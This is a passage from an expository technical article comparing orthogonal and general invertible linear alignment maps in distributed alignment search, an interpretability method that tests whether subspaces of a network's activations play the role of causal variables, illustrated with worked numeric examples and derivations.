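# Linear and orthogonal alignment maps: matching subspaces of a neural network to causal variables

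## How a subspace is matched to a causal variable

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computation inside it. DAS starts with a short algorithm that might describe how a trained network solves a task, then searches the network for something that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and researchers have since applied it to networks ranging from those with sixteen-neuron layers to language models with billions of parameters.

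The search looks for a matrix that changes the coordinates of the network's internal state so that a few of the new coordinates represent only the causal variable, if the network represents it at all. The search can be restricted to orthogonal matrices or allow any invertible matrix, and these two options can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

### Activations, causal variables and interventions

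A network processes an input layer by layer. At each layer, it produces a list of $d$ numbers called its activation or hidden state, written $h$, in which each number is the value of one neuron. A language model has one such list at each layer for each position in the text. In a plain feed-forward network, the later layers get all their information about the input from $h$, so any earlier result they use must be encoded in $h$.

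The hypothesised algorithm is the high-level model. It is a small causal model: a set of variables, with a rule for each that computes its value from other variables. The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the correct output is the truth value of $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. So A, A, B, B gives True because both pairs match, A, B, C, D also gives True because neither does, and A, B, C, C gives False. The obvious high-level model has two causal variables between input and output:

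$$V_1 = (x_1 = x_2), \qquad V_2 = (x_3 = x_4), \qquad \text{output} = (V_1 = V_2)$$

Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on this task, using a random vector to represent each object. The network reached perfect accuracy, even on vectors that had not occurred in training. Accuracy alone does not show whether the network computes $V_1$, because an algorithm that keeps the identity of $x_1$ and makes every comparison in the last step would produce the same output on every input. An intervention is needed to distinguish between the two algorithms.

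An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. In the high-level model, one runs the source and notes the value of $V_1$, then runs the base, overwrites its $V_1$ with the noted value, and lets the last rule finish the job. For example:

| | Objects | $V_1$ | $V_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, B, C, C | False | True | False |
| Source | D, D, E, G | True | False | False |
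| Base, with $V_1$ from the source | A, B, C, C | True | True | True |

Base and source both give False, but the prediction after the intervention is True, so a network that merely copied the source's output would fail on this pair. The pair also distinguishes the two algorithms, because if the intermediate variable were $x_1$ itself, the intervention would replace A with D, making the four objects D, B, C, C and the prediction False.

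The same operation on a network, in its simplest form, replaces a single neuron $i$ of the base activation $h^b$ by its value in the source activation $h^s$:

$$h^{s \to b} = (h^b_1, \dots, h^s_i, \dots, h^b_d)$$

The network then continues from the altered activation to an output. Many papers call this activation patching.

If interventions on the network always have the effects that the high-level model predicts, then the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer this as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm. Their condition requires a translation from states of the system to states of the algorithm. Intervening on the system and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running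 the algorithm. Whether a system counts as implementing an algorithm therefore depends largely on which translations we allow.

### Why one neuron is seldom enough

A small network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* does the equality task on single bits, and its first hidden layer contains these two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

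Both neurons are 0 when the bits match. When the bits differ, one neuron is 1, and which one depends on which bit is larger. For example, if the base begins 0, 1 and the source begins 1, 1, the neurons are (0, 1) in the base and (0, 0) in the source. Copying only the first neuron from the source to the base changes nothing, but copying both correctly changes "unequal" to "equal".

There the variable at least has two neurons to itself, and a search through groups of neurons would come upon them. It gets harder when variables share neurons. Geiger and colleagues make the point with a two-neuron network for the logical AND of two bits. Its hidden layer turns the input by 20 degrees:

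$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The output is True when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The high-level model has one variable for each bit and computes their AND.

Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and we intervene on the first variable. In the high-level model, the first variable becomes 1 and the second stays 1, so the output is True. In the network, the base activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source activation is (0.60, 1.28). Swapping in the source value of the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs False, even though it gives the correct output for every input when there is no intervention.

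But one can describe the same two numbers differently. Turn the activation back by 20 degrees, and call the new coordinates $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2$$

The first new coordinate is exactly the first bit, and the second is the second bit. Base and source become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the base's $y_1$ with the source's gives (1, 1), and turning forward again gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 0.08 above the threshold, so the network outputs True, as the high-level model predicts. The network already contained the variable during the first attempt, which failed only because it treated neurons as the units.

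Researchers disagree about how often trained networks are like this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes three views. According to the privileged bases hypothesis, networks naturally encode information in single neurons, and there is some evidence for this, such as individual neurons in language models with a readable meaning. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode information in linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional relatives), of which single neurons are a special case. A third view also allows curved arrangements. DAS with a matrix assumes the linear representation hypothesis.

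### The search

The AND network's rotation was known in advance. In a network trained on data, nobody knows the right coordinates, and there are too many ways to pick neurons or directions to check by hand. DAS finds the coordinates by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, while keeping the network's weights frozen. The matrix $W$ maps activations to the new coordinates.

1. Choose a causal variable, say $V_1$, a layer of the network, and a subspace size $k$, the number of new coordinates that $V_1$ is to have.
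2. Draw a base and a source, and work out in the high-level model what the output $y^*$ should be once $V_1$ comes from the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs as far as the chosen layer, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
4. Map both to the new coordinates, $W h_b$ and $W h_s$.
5. Overwrite the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and leave the rest alone.
6. Map the result back with $W^{-1}$ and let the network finish its forward pass from there.
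7. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's output and $y^*$, which is $-\log$ of the probability that the network gives to $y^*$.
8. Adjust $W$ a little to lower this number, and repeat with new pairs.

Steps 4 to 6 fit in one formula. If $P$ is the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, the altered activation and the loss are

$$h' = W^{-1}\big(P\,W h_s + (I - P)\,W h_b\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(W) = -\sum_n \log p\big(y^{*(n)} \mid h'^{(n)}\big)$$

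where $n$ runs over the training pairs and $p$ is the output probability of the frozen network when it continues from $h'$.

The loss depends only on the final output. No term checks that the $k$ coordinates take one value when $x_1 = x_2$ and another when $x_1 \neq x_2$. Sutter and colleagues point out that practitioners take a map with a low loss as sufficient evidence of the abstraction, although the formal definition also requires a translation from the coordinates to the values of the variable.

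The procedure is almost the same with two causal variables. Each variable has its own block of coordinates and its own source. For the equality task, Geiger and colleagues swapped one block in some examples and both in others. They trained an orthogonal $W$ on 640,000 such examples in under ten minutes on a single graphics card. Because the outcome depends on where the optimisation starts, they ran it with three random seeds and kept the best result.

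In this basic version, gradient descent does not learn the subspace size. Researchers usually train once for each candidate size and keep the best one. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does this, also with an orthogonal matrix. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, describes a later variant, Boundless DAS, which learns the sizes and the rotation together. The remaining coordinates hold everything else that the layer carries, including activity with no effect on the task.

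### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score for a trained map is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Over $M$ pairs that played no part in training,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_m = y^*_m\big]$$

where $\hat{y}_m$ is the network's most probable output after the intervention, and the bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 if not. The main tables of Geiger and colleagues are an exception on one point: they give IIA on the training interventions, although the appendix follows it on unseen ones too. Later work mostly sticks to held-out pairs.

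An IIA value is hard to interpret without a baseline. Geiger and colleagues balanced the two labels of the equality task, so an uninformative map scores about 0.5, and 0.6 is a poor result. IIA also can't be inferred from ordinary accuracy. The AND network is correct on every input but still fails some of the interventions when neurons are used as coordinates.

A value of 1 should mean that swapping these $k$ coordinates has the same effect on the output as swapping $V_1$. The subspace would then fill the causal role of the variable, and the high-level model would be an accurate, if simplified, description of how the network gets to its answer. Geiger and colleagues read lower values as degrees of approximation. They also recommend comparing high-level models with each other, which seems wise, since a score of 0.9 for the equality model is easier to interpret alongside the score of the "identity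 of $x_1$" model on the same layer.

Still, the score is limited as evidence because gradient descent chose the map to make the interventions give the right results. The more freedom the map has, the less surprising it is that some map succeeds. Testing on held-out pairs only guards against overfitting to the training pairs, so interpreting the score also requires knowing what kinds of map were allowed.

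### Orthogonal and invertible matrices

A square matrix is invertible if another matrix undoes it. Different activations then have different new coordinates, so each activation can be recovered from its coordinates. DAS needs this property because step 6 converts the new coordinates back into an activation that the network can use.

An orthogonal matrix meets a stricter condition: its rows all have length one and stand at right angles to each other. Such a matrix preserves every length and every angle. It can rotate the space or mirror it, and that is all. Its inverse is simply its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. Here is one matrix of each kind:

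$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.94 & 0.34 \\ -0.34 & 0.94 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$R$, the rotation that worked for the AND network, is orthogonal. $S$, a shear, is invertible (subtracting the second coordinate from the first undoes it) but not orthogonal. It leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), so a vector of length 1 grows to length 1.41 and the right angle between the two vectors shrinks to 45 degrees. An invertible matrix may also stretch some directions more than others.

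The extra freedom helps when, for example, a layer stores $x_1 - x_2$ in its first neuron and $x_2$ in its second. $S$ adds the two to recover $x_1$ in the first coordinate and keeps $x_2$ in the second. No orthogonal matrix can do both, because the required directions, (1, 1) and (0, 1), are 45 degrees apart, and the rows of an orthogonal matrix are perpendicular.

If networks keep their variables along directions that are not perpendicular, an orthogonal search can return a low IIA for a variable that the network uses. A wider class of maps removes that restriction, but it also gives the search more ways to produce the right outputs, including some that play no part in the network's normal operation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat rotations and invertible linear maps as separate classes. They prove that under certain conditions an invertible map can pass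 the test for a variable that the network never computes, and they prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. Geiger and colleagues originally kept the matrix orthogonal so that the search would be about rotation and not scaling, but they add that this is not required in principle. Their definition of the intervention allows any invertible function, including non-linear ones.

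Papers on alignment maps use "linear" inconsistently, which obscures the distinction between linear and orthogonal maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues compare "linear maps" with non-linear ones, but they define a linear map as an orthogonal matrix, so their results for "linear" alignment do not directly cover shears or stretches. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise refers to "linear features" and optimises an orthogonal matrix. By contrast, *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which fits maps between the internal spaces of different face-recognition networks, uses "linear alignment" only for the unconstrained matrix and calls the orthogonal one Procrustes. The name DAS does not identify the class of map either, because *Addressing divergent representations from causal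 interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines DAS with an "alignment function" that need only be invertible.

"Rotation" is the safer word, though slightly loose, because strictly it excludes reflections, which the usual software for orthogonal matrices allows. Reflections make no difference to DAS, since flipping the sign of a coordinate does not change which part of the activation the intervention swaps. Below, "orthogonal" refers to any orthogonal matrix, including reflections, and "linear" refers to any invertible matrix.

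## What orthogonal and linear maps can each do to an activation

An alignment map affects the network only through the altered activation $h'$, so any difference between orthogonal and linear maps has to show up there. Let $D$ be the selector, the diagonal matrix that keeps the first $k$ new coordinates and sets the rest to zero. (The formula in the previous section called it $P$, a letter with a better use here.) Multiplying out the intervention gives

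$$h' = W^{-1}\big(D\,W h_s + (I - D)\,W h_b\big) = h_b + W^{-1} D\,W\,(h_s - h_b)$$

because $W^{-1} W h_b$ is just $h_b$. With $P = W^{-1} D\,W$ this becomes

$$h' = h_b + P\,(h_s - h_b)$$

The intervention multiplies the difference between the source and base activations by a $d \times d$ matrix $P$, which is the same for every pair of inputs, and adds the result to the base activation. Two alignment maps with the same $P$ therefore have the same loss and the same IIA on any data, even if their own matrices differ. To compare orthogonal and linear maps, we only need to know which matrices $P$ each class can produce.

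### Perpendicular and oblique projections

Applying $P$ twice has the same effect as applying it once:

$$P^2 = W^{-1} D\,W\,W^{-1} D\,W = W^{-1} D^2\,W = W^{-1} D\,W = P$$

A matrix with this property is a projection. It splits every vector into two parts, keeps one and deletes the other. Its range is the set of vectors it leaves unchanged, and its kernel is the set of vectors it sends to zero. For $P$, the range is the set of linear combinations of the first $k$ columns of $W^{-1}$, and the kernel is the set of vectors orthogonal to the first $k$ rows of $W$. The intervention adds the part of the difference in the range to the base and discards the part in the kernel.

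If $W$ is orthogonal, then $W^{-1} = W^\top$ and $P = W^\top D\,W$, which is a symmetric matrix. The range and kernel of a symmetric projection are perpendicular. To see this, take $u$ in the range and $v$ in the kernel:

$$\langle u, v\rangle = \langle Pu, v\rangle = \langle u, Pv\rangle = \langle u, 0\rangle = 0$$

A projection is orthogonal if its range and kernel are perpendicular, and oblique otherwise. An orthogonal projection moves each point onto the range along a line perpendicular to the range, while an oblique projection moves points at a slant.

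The shear $S$ from the previous section gives an oblique projection. With $k = 1$,

$$P = S^{-1} D\,S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The range of $P$ is the line through (1, 0) and its kernel is the line through (1, −1), so the two lines meet at 45 degrees. In the layer that stores $x_1 - x_2$ in its first neuron and $x_2$ in its second, $P$ adds the changes in both neurons, which gives the change in $x_1$, and puts the sum into the first neuron. This leaves the second neuron unchanged and gives the layer the values it should have when $x_1$ is replaced and $x_2$ is kept.

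Any $k$-dimensional range and $(d-k)$-dimensional kernel are possible if they share only the zero vector. Using a basis of the range followed by a basis of the kernel as the columns of $W^{-1}$ gives an intervention with that range and kernel. If the two are perpendicular, both bases can consist of perpendicular unit vectors, which makes $W$ orthogonal. A linear search therefore covers all projections of rank $k$, while an orthogonal search covers only those whose range and kernel are perpendicular. A non-orthogonal $W$ can still give an orthogonal projection. For example, a $W$ that multiplies each neuron by a different nonzero factor gives the same $P$ as the identity matrix.

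A paper that refers to "orthogonal subspaces" may have used either an orthogonal map or a more general linear one. Geiger and colleagues use the phrase in a definition that does not require an orthogonal map, as does *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In both definitions, the right angles are between the new coordinate axes, so they are there whatever $W$ is. The corresponding directions in activation space are also at right angles if $W$ is orthogonal, but generally not otherwise.

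### Differences between maps that have no effect

One might hope to gain something by adding a constant vector $c$ to the map, so that the new coordinates are $Wh + c$. This would let the search centre the coordinates wherever it liked. But the inverse map has to subtract $c$ again:

$$h' = W^{-1}\big(D(Wh_s + c) + (I - D)(Wh_b + c) - c\big)$$

The terms $Dc$ and $(I-D)c$ add up to $c$, which cancels the final $-c$. The offset therefore does not affect any intervention, and the results below for linear maps also hold for affine maps.

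Much of $W$ has no effect either. Suppose one mixes the first $k$ new coordinates among themselves with an invertible $k \times k$ matrix, and the other $d-k$ among themselves with another. The combined mixing matrix $M$ has two blocks, and it makes no difference whether one applies $M$ or the selector first, so $MD = DM$. The new alignment map $MW$ then gives

$$(MW)^{-1} D\,(MW) = W^{-1} M^{-1} D\,M\,W = W^{-1} D\,W$$

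This is the same $P$ as before. Conversely, two maps with the same $P$ can differ only by a mixing matrix of this kind. DAS therefore identifies a range and a kernel, but not individual coordinates inside either. If a search with $k = 8$ finds a good subspace, its third coordinate is not special, because infinitely many equally good maps have a different third coordinate. The scale of a coordinate is also meaningless, since doubling a row of $W$ halves the matching column of $W^{-1}$.

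Subtracting the redundant numbers gives the real size of each search. An invertible $d \times d$ matrix has $d^2$ free entries, and the mixing uses up $k^2 + (d-k)^2$ of them:

$$d^2 - k^2 - (d-k)^2 = 2k(d-k)$$

An orthogonal $n \times n$ matrix has $n(n-1)/2$ degrees of freedom, because its rows must have length one and be perpendicular. The mixing matrices must now be orthogonal as well, so the count is

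$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2} - \frac{k(k-1)}{2} - \frac{(d-k)(d-k-1)}{2} = k(d-k)$$

The interventions that a linear map can produce have exactly twice as many degrees of freedom as those that an orthogonal map can produce, whatever $d$ and $k$ are. For $k = 1$ and $d = 4096$, a common width for language models with around eight billion parameters, a full invertible matrix has 16,777,216 degrees of freedom and a full orthogonal matrix has 8,386,560. The interventions have only 8,190 degrees of freedom for the linear map and 4,095 for the orthogonal map.

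The implementation of DAS in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, saves computation by training only the $k$ perpendicular vectors that define the subspace. The other rows of the orthogonal matrix don't matter, because any way of completing it gives the same intervention. With a linear map, the first $k$ rows fix the kernel but not the range, so a similar shortcut would also have to train $k$ vectors for the range.

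But the factor of two is a misleading measure of flexibility, because it reflects only the number of directions in which a search can move, not how far it can go. An oblique projection can go much further than an orthogonal one, and the simplest example is an intervention on a single coordinate.

### Reading along one direction and writing along another

With $k = 1$, only the first row of $W$ and the first column of $W^{-1}$ remain in $P$. Call them $r$ and $w$. Then

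$$P = w\,r^\top, \qquad h' = h_b + \langle r,\; h_s - h_b\rangle\, w, \qquad \langle r, w\rangle = 1$$

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues derive this form of the intervention. The vector $r$ is the read direction, along which the intervention measures how much source and base differ. The vector $w$ is the write direction, along which it then moves the base by that amount. Their inner product is 1 because $W W^{-1}$ is the identity matrix, and this condition makes the operation a proper swap. After the intervention, the reading along $r$ is

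$$\langle r, h'\rangle = \langle r, h_b\rangle + \langle r, h_s - h_b\rangle\,\langle r, w\rangle = \langle r, h_s\rangle$$

which is the source's reading. If base and source already agree along $r$, nothing moves at all.

If $W$ is orthogonal, its inverse is its transpose, so the first column of $W^{-1}$ is the first row of $W$. The read and write directions are therefore the same unit vector $v$, and $h' = h_b + \langle v, h_s - h_b\rangle\, v$. The AND network from the previous section fits this form, with $v$ = (0.94, 0.34). Its weights encode the two bits along perpendicular directions, so the direction that best detects a change in the first bit is also the direction to move along to change it.

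A linear map can use any two vectors $r$ and $w$ with inner product 1. The proof by Sutter and colleagues builds the matrix from the mirror reflection that sends $w$ onto the first coordinate axis. Rows 2 to $d$ of the reflection's matrix are perpendicular to $w$ and to each other. The proof keeps these rows and replaces the first with $r$. Since $r$ is not perpendicular to $w$, it can't be a combination of the other rows, so the new matrix is invertible, and its inverse has $w$ as its first column. Sutter and colleagues apply the construction to one particular pair, but it needs only $\langle r, w\rangle = 1$. This condition doesn't require the network itself to connect the two directions, so a linear map can join a direction that separates inputs to an unrelated one that steers outputs.

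### A rotation and a 2×2 matrix are enough

All but one of the rows in that construction are perpendicular unit vectors, which suggests that a one-dimensional intervention doesn't need a full invertible matrix. Since $r$ and $w$ span at most a plane, we can choose an orthogonal matrix $Q$ whose first two rows lie in a plane containing both. In the rotated coordinates, only the first two entries of each vector can be non-zero, and we call these pairs of entries $\tilde r$ and $\tilde w$. Rotation preserves inner products, so $\langle \tilde r, \tilde w\rangle$ is still 1. Let $L$ be the 2×2 matrix with $\tilde r$ as its first row and a non-zero vector perpendicular to $\tilde w$ as its second. $L$ is invertible, and the first column of its inverse is $\tilde w$. Applying $Q$ and then applying $L$ to the first two coordinates therefore gives an alignment map with read direction $r$ and write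 direction $w$.

Choosing a plane in $d$ dimensions takes $2(d-2)$ numbers, and choosing one line in that plane for the range and another for the kernel takes two more. For $d = 4096$, that makes 8,188 + 2 = 8,190 degrees of freedom, the same as for all invertible matrices.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues trained maps of this kind, which they call rotation+linear, and intervened on the first coordinate. They describe the class as only marginally more expressive than rotations and much more constrained than the full set of invertible linear maps. That is fair as a description of the matrices, but it understates what the interventions can do, because with one swapped coordinate the class can do everything that any invertible matrix can. Their results for $k = 1$ therefore apply to invertible linear maps in general.

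Their code also requires the 2×2 matrix to be symmetric with positive stretch factors, which leaves the set of possible interventions unchanged, although they regard it as a further restriction. Any invertible 2×2 matrix is a rotation or reflection followed by a symmetric stretch with positive factors, and the orthogonal matrix that comes before it can absorb the rotation or reflection. The requirement could still affect how easily gradient descent finds a good map, since two ways of writing down the same set of interventions can have quite different loss surfaces.

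For a $k$-dimensional subspace, the $k$ read vectors and $k$ write vectors together span at most $2k$ dimensions, so a rotation followed by an invertible $2k \times 2k$ matrix can express every linear intervention on $k$ coordinates.

### How far each map can move the base

An orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector. If $x = h_s - h_b$, the parts $Px$ and $x - Px$ are perpendicular, and by Pythagoras

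$$\|x\|^2 = \|Px\|^2 + \|x - Px\|^2$$

so $\|Px\| \le \|x\|$, for every subspace size. The base moves at most as far as the distance between base and source.

The right angle restricts $h'$ even more tightly. Because the line from $h_b$ to $h'$ always meets the line from $h'$ to $h_s$ at 90 degrees, $h'$ lies on the sphere whose diameter is the segment from $h_b$ to $h_s$. This holds for every orthogonal map and every $k$. For a single pair of activations, an oblique projection can put $h'$ almost anywhere. To get a displacement $y$ that does not point along the line through base and source, one can choose a projection $P$ whose range is spanned by $y$ and whose kernel contains $x - y$. Then $Px = Py + P(x - y) = y$. A trained map has far less freedom in practice because it has to work for all pairs at once, but each pair still constrains it much less than it would constrain an orthogonal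 map.

For $k = 1$ there is an exact bound on the stretching. The displacement is $\langle r, x\rangle\, w$, and its length is largest, relative to $x$, when $x$ points along $r$. The factor is then $\|r\|\,\|w\|$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $r$ and $w$. Since $\langle r, w\rangle = \|r\|\,\|w\|\cos\theta = 1$,

$$\frac{\|Px\|}{\|x\|} \;\le\; \|r\|\,\|w\| = \frac{1}{\cos\theta}$$

An orthogonal map has $\theta = 0$ and a factor of 1. The factor is 1.41 at 45 degrees, 2 at 60 degrees, 5.8 at 80 degrees and 57 at 89 degrees, and it grows without limit as $r$ and $w$ approach perpendicular. With a factor of 57, a slight difference between two activations, perhaps one that no later layer responds to, becomes a large change in a direction that the network does respond to. For larger $k$ the bound is the same, with $\theta$ as the largest principal angle between the read and write subspaces.

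Stretching isn't always suspicious, however. Sometimes the correct intervention requires it.

### Two variables that are not perpendicular

Imagine a layer of two neurons that encodes a variable $A$ along (1, 0) and a variable $B$ along (0.707, 0.707), with 45 degrees between them. Both variables take the values −1 and +1. The activation is

$$h = A\,(1,\, 0) + B\,(0.707,\, 0.707)$$

From an activation one can recover the variables as $A = h_1 - h_2$ and $B = 1.414\,h_2$.

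Let the base have $A = -1$ and $B = +1$, and let the source have $A = +1$ and $B = -1$. Then $h_b$ = (−0.29, 0.71), $h_s$ = (0.29, −0.71), and $h_s - h_b$ = (0.59, −1.41). Taking $A$ from the source should give $A = +1$ and $B = +1$, which is the activation (1.71, 0.71). To get there, the base has to move by (2, 0), a distance of 2. But source and base are only 1.53 apart, and an orthogonal map can't move the base farther than that, so no orthogonal map can produce the correct activation.

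A linear map reaches exactly the right activation with read direction $r$ = (1, −1) and write direction $w$ = (1, 0). The reading of the difference along $r$ is 0.59 + 1.41 = 2, so the map moves the base by 2 along $w$. A change in $B$ doesn't affect the reading, because $r$ is perpendicular to the encoding of $B$. Since $w$ is the encoding of $A$, writing along it doesn't affect $B$ either.

An orthogonal map has one direction for both jobs, and the obvious choices each do only one of them properly:

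| Intervention | Altered activation | $A$ (should be +1) | $B$ (should be +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: read (1, −1), write (1, 0) | (1.71, 0.71) | +1 | +1 |
| Orthogonal: (1, 0) | (0.29, 0.71) | −0.41 | +1 |
| Orthogonal: (1, −1)/√2 | (0.71, −0.29) | +1 | −0.41 |

Writing along (1, 0) changes only $A$, but reading along it also picks up $B$. Since the change in $B$ has the opposite sign to the change in $A$, most of the difference cancels, so the base moves by 0.59 instead of 2 and $A$ stays negative. Reading along (1, −1)/√2 picks up only $A$, so $A$ reaches the correct value, but writing along it also pushes $B$ below zero.

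*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a benefit of DAS with an orthogonal matrix: one can change a variable's value without affecting other information. This claim depends on the paper's assumption that an orthogonal matrix separates the variables. No orthogonal matrix separates $A$ and $B$ in the layer above, because if one new coordinate depends on only one of the variables, the coordinate perpendicular to it depends on both.

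One invertible matrix separates both variables:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1.414 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.707 \\ 0 & 0.707 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of $W$ compute $A$ and $B$ from the activation, and the columns of $W^{-1}$ are the directions along which the layer encodes them. This is true of any linear map that fits perfectly. The amount of stretching depends on the angle between the encoding directions. If they are $\alpha$ degrees apart in a two-neuron layer, the angle between $r$ and $w$ is $90 - \alpha$, and the largest stretch is $1/\sin\alpha$, which is about 5.8 when the directions are 10 degrees apart. These angles use the neurons as coordinates and would be different in other coordinates.

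### Why a larger subspace is no substitute

A researcher who gets a low IIA from an orthogonal search with $k = 1$ will usually try a larger $k$. That is sensible if the variable itself needs several dimensions. It doesn't cure the problem in the example. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the directions that encode $A$ and $B$. An exact swap of $A$ has to copy all of $u_A$ and nothing of $u_B$, so $P u_A = u_A$ and $P u_B = 0$. If $P$ is an orthogonal projection, of whatever rank, then

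$$\langle u_A, u_B\rangle = \langle P u_A, u_B\rangle = \langle u_A, P u_B\rangle = 0$$

An orthogonal map allows an exact swap only if the encodings of $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular. Otherwise, enlarging the subspace to include all of $u_A$ also copies some of $B$. In the two-neuron layer, the only larger subspace is the whole activation space, so the swap copies everything.

Doubling $k$ in the orthogonal search nearly makes up the difference in degrees of freedom. For $d = 4096$, an orthogonal search with $k = 2$ has 8,188 degrees of freedom, against 8,190 for a linear search with $k = 1$. This is a reasonable match for controlling overfitting, but the interventions still differ in kind. The orthogonal one copies the activation's component in a plane and never stretches it, while the linear one copies a single reading and may stretch it without limit.

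The proof is about exact swaps of the activation. IIA is a weaker requirement because it checks only the network's output, so a map can satisfy it while producing the wrong activation.

### How IIA can hide the difference

Suppose the encodings are further apart, at 60 degrees, so that the layer encodes $A$ along (1, 0) and $B$ along (0.5, 0.866). The exact linear intervention now reads along (1, −0.577) and writes along (1, 0). An orthogonal intervention could instead use a single direction halfway between those read and write directions, $v$ = (cos 15°, −sin 15°) = (0.966, −0.259). If $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the source values minus the base values, this orthogonal intervention changes $A$ by $1.077\,\Delta A + 0.289\,\Delta B$ and $B$ by $-0.289\,\Delta A - 0.077\,\Delta B$. A perfect intervention would change $A$ by $\Delta A$ and leave $B$ unchanged.

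There are sixteen pairs of base and source. The table gives the eight with $A = -1$ in the base, and the other eight are the same with all signs reversed.

| Base $(A, B)$ | Source $(A, B)$ | Correct result | Result with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) |
| (−1, +1) | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) | (+1.15, +0.42) |
| (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) | (−1.58, +1.15) |
| (−1, +1) | (+1, −1) | (+1, +1) | (+0.58, +0.58) |
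| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (+1, −1) | (+1, −1) | (+1.15, −1.58) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) | (−0.42, −1.15) |
| (−1, −1) | (+1, +1) | (+1, −1) | (+1.73, −1.73) |

Most of the values are wrong, some by more than half, but every sign is right. If the later layers use only the signs of $A$ and $B$, the orthogonal map has an IIA of 1, the same as the exact linear map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls a subspace behaviourally binary if it affects the output only through the signs of its coordinates.

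How much the error lowers IIA depends on the later layers. Suppose they compute "$A$ and $B$ are both +1" by adding the two variables and comparing the sum with a threshold. On unaltered activations the sum is 2 if both are +1, and otherwise 0 or −2, so any threshold between 0 and 2 gives perfect accuracy. With a threshold of 1, the orthogonal map passes all sixteen interventions. With a threshold of 1.5, it fails on the pair that gives (+0.58, +0.58), where the sum is 1.15, and IIA drops to 0.94. With a threshold of 1.6, three pairs fail and IIA is 0.81. The three networks have the same encodings and give the same answers on every input. The exact linear map has an IIA of 1 on all of them.

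At 45 degrees the orthogonal map no longer has this margin. When base and source differ only in $A$, the sign of $B$ stays correct only if the chosen direction is within 22.5 degrees of one of the two neuron axes. When they differ only in $B$, the sign of $A$ stays correct only if the direction is more than 22.5 degrees from both axes. No direction satisfies both conditions, so in a two-neuron layer the orthogonal map would cause detectable errors even if the network used only the signs. With a third neuron, the map can get all sixteen pairs of signs right, as long as the later layers don't respond to that neuron. It can do this with a direction that leans about 23 degrees out of the plane and is otherwise midway between (1, 0) and (1, −1), because the tilt shortens all the displacements within the plane.

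A high IIA from an orthogonal map is weak evidence that a network encodes its variables at right angles, because the encodings could be 60 degrees apart and later layers could still produce the right output despite the map's error. A linear map might score higher than an orthogonal one because the encodings aren't perpendicular, or because linear maps can stretch activations and combine unrelated directions. Tests of the difference between the two kinds of map are more sensitive when the output depends on the size of a variable and not just its sign.

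## Whether right angles between subspaces mean anything

An orthogonal map can swap one variable exactly only if the network encodes it at right angles to the others. This restriction would be harmless if separate variables had to be perpendicular, and there is a natural argument that they do:

1. In the high-level model, one can set two variables independently. Changing $V_1$ leaves $V_2$ as it was.
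2. If the network implements the model, one can also independently set the two parts of the activation that play these roles.
3. Independent setting is possible only if the two parts are perpendicular subspaces.
4. So a search over orthogonal maps misses nothing.

The premise about the high-level model is sound. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues' account of implementation requires interventions on two different variables to give the same result in either order. It is reasonable to expect the same independence in the network, but the subspaces don't have to be at right angles to have it.

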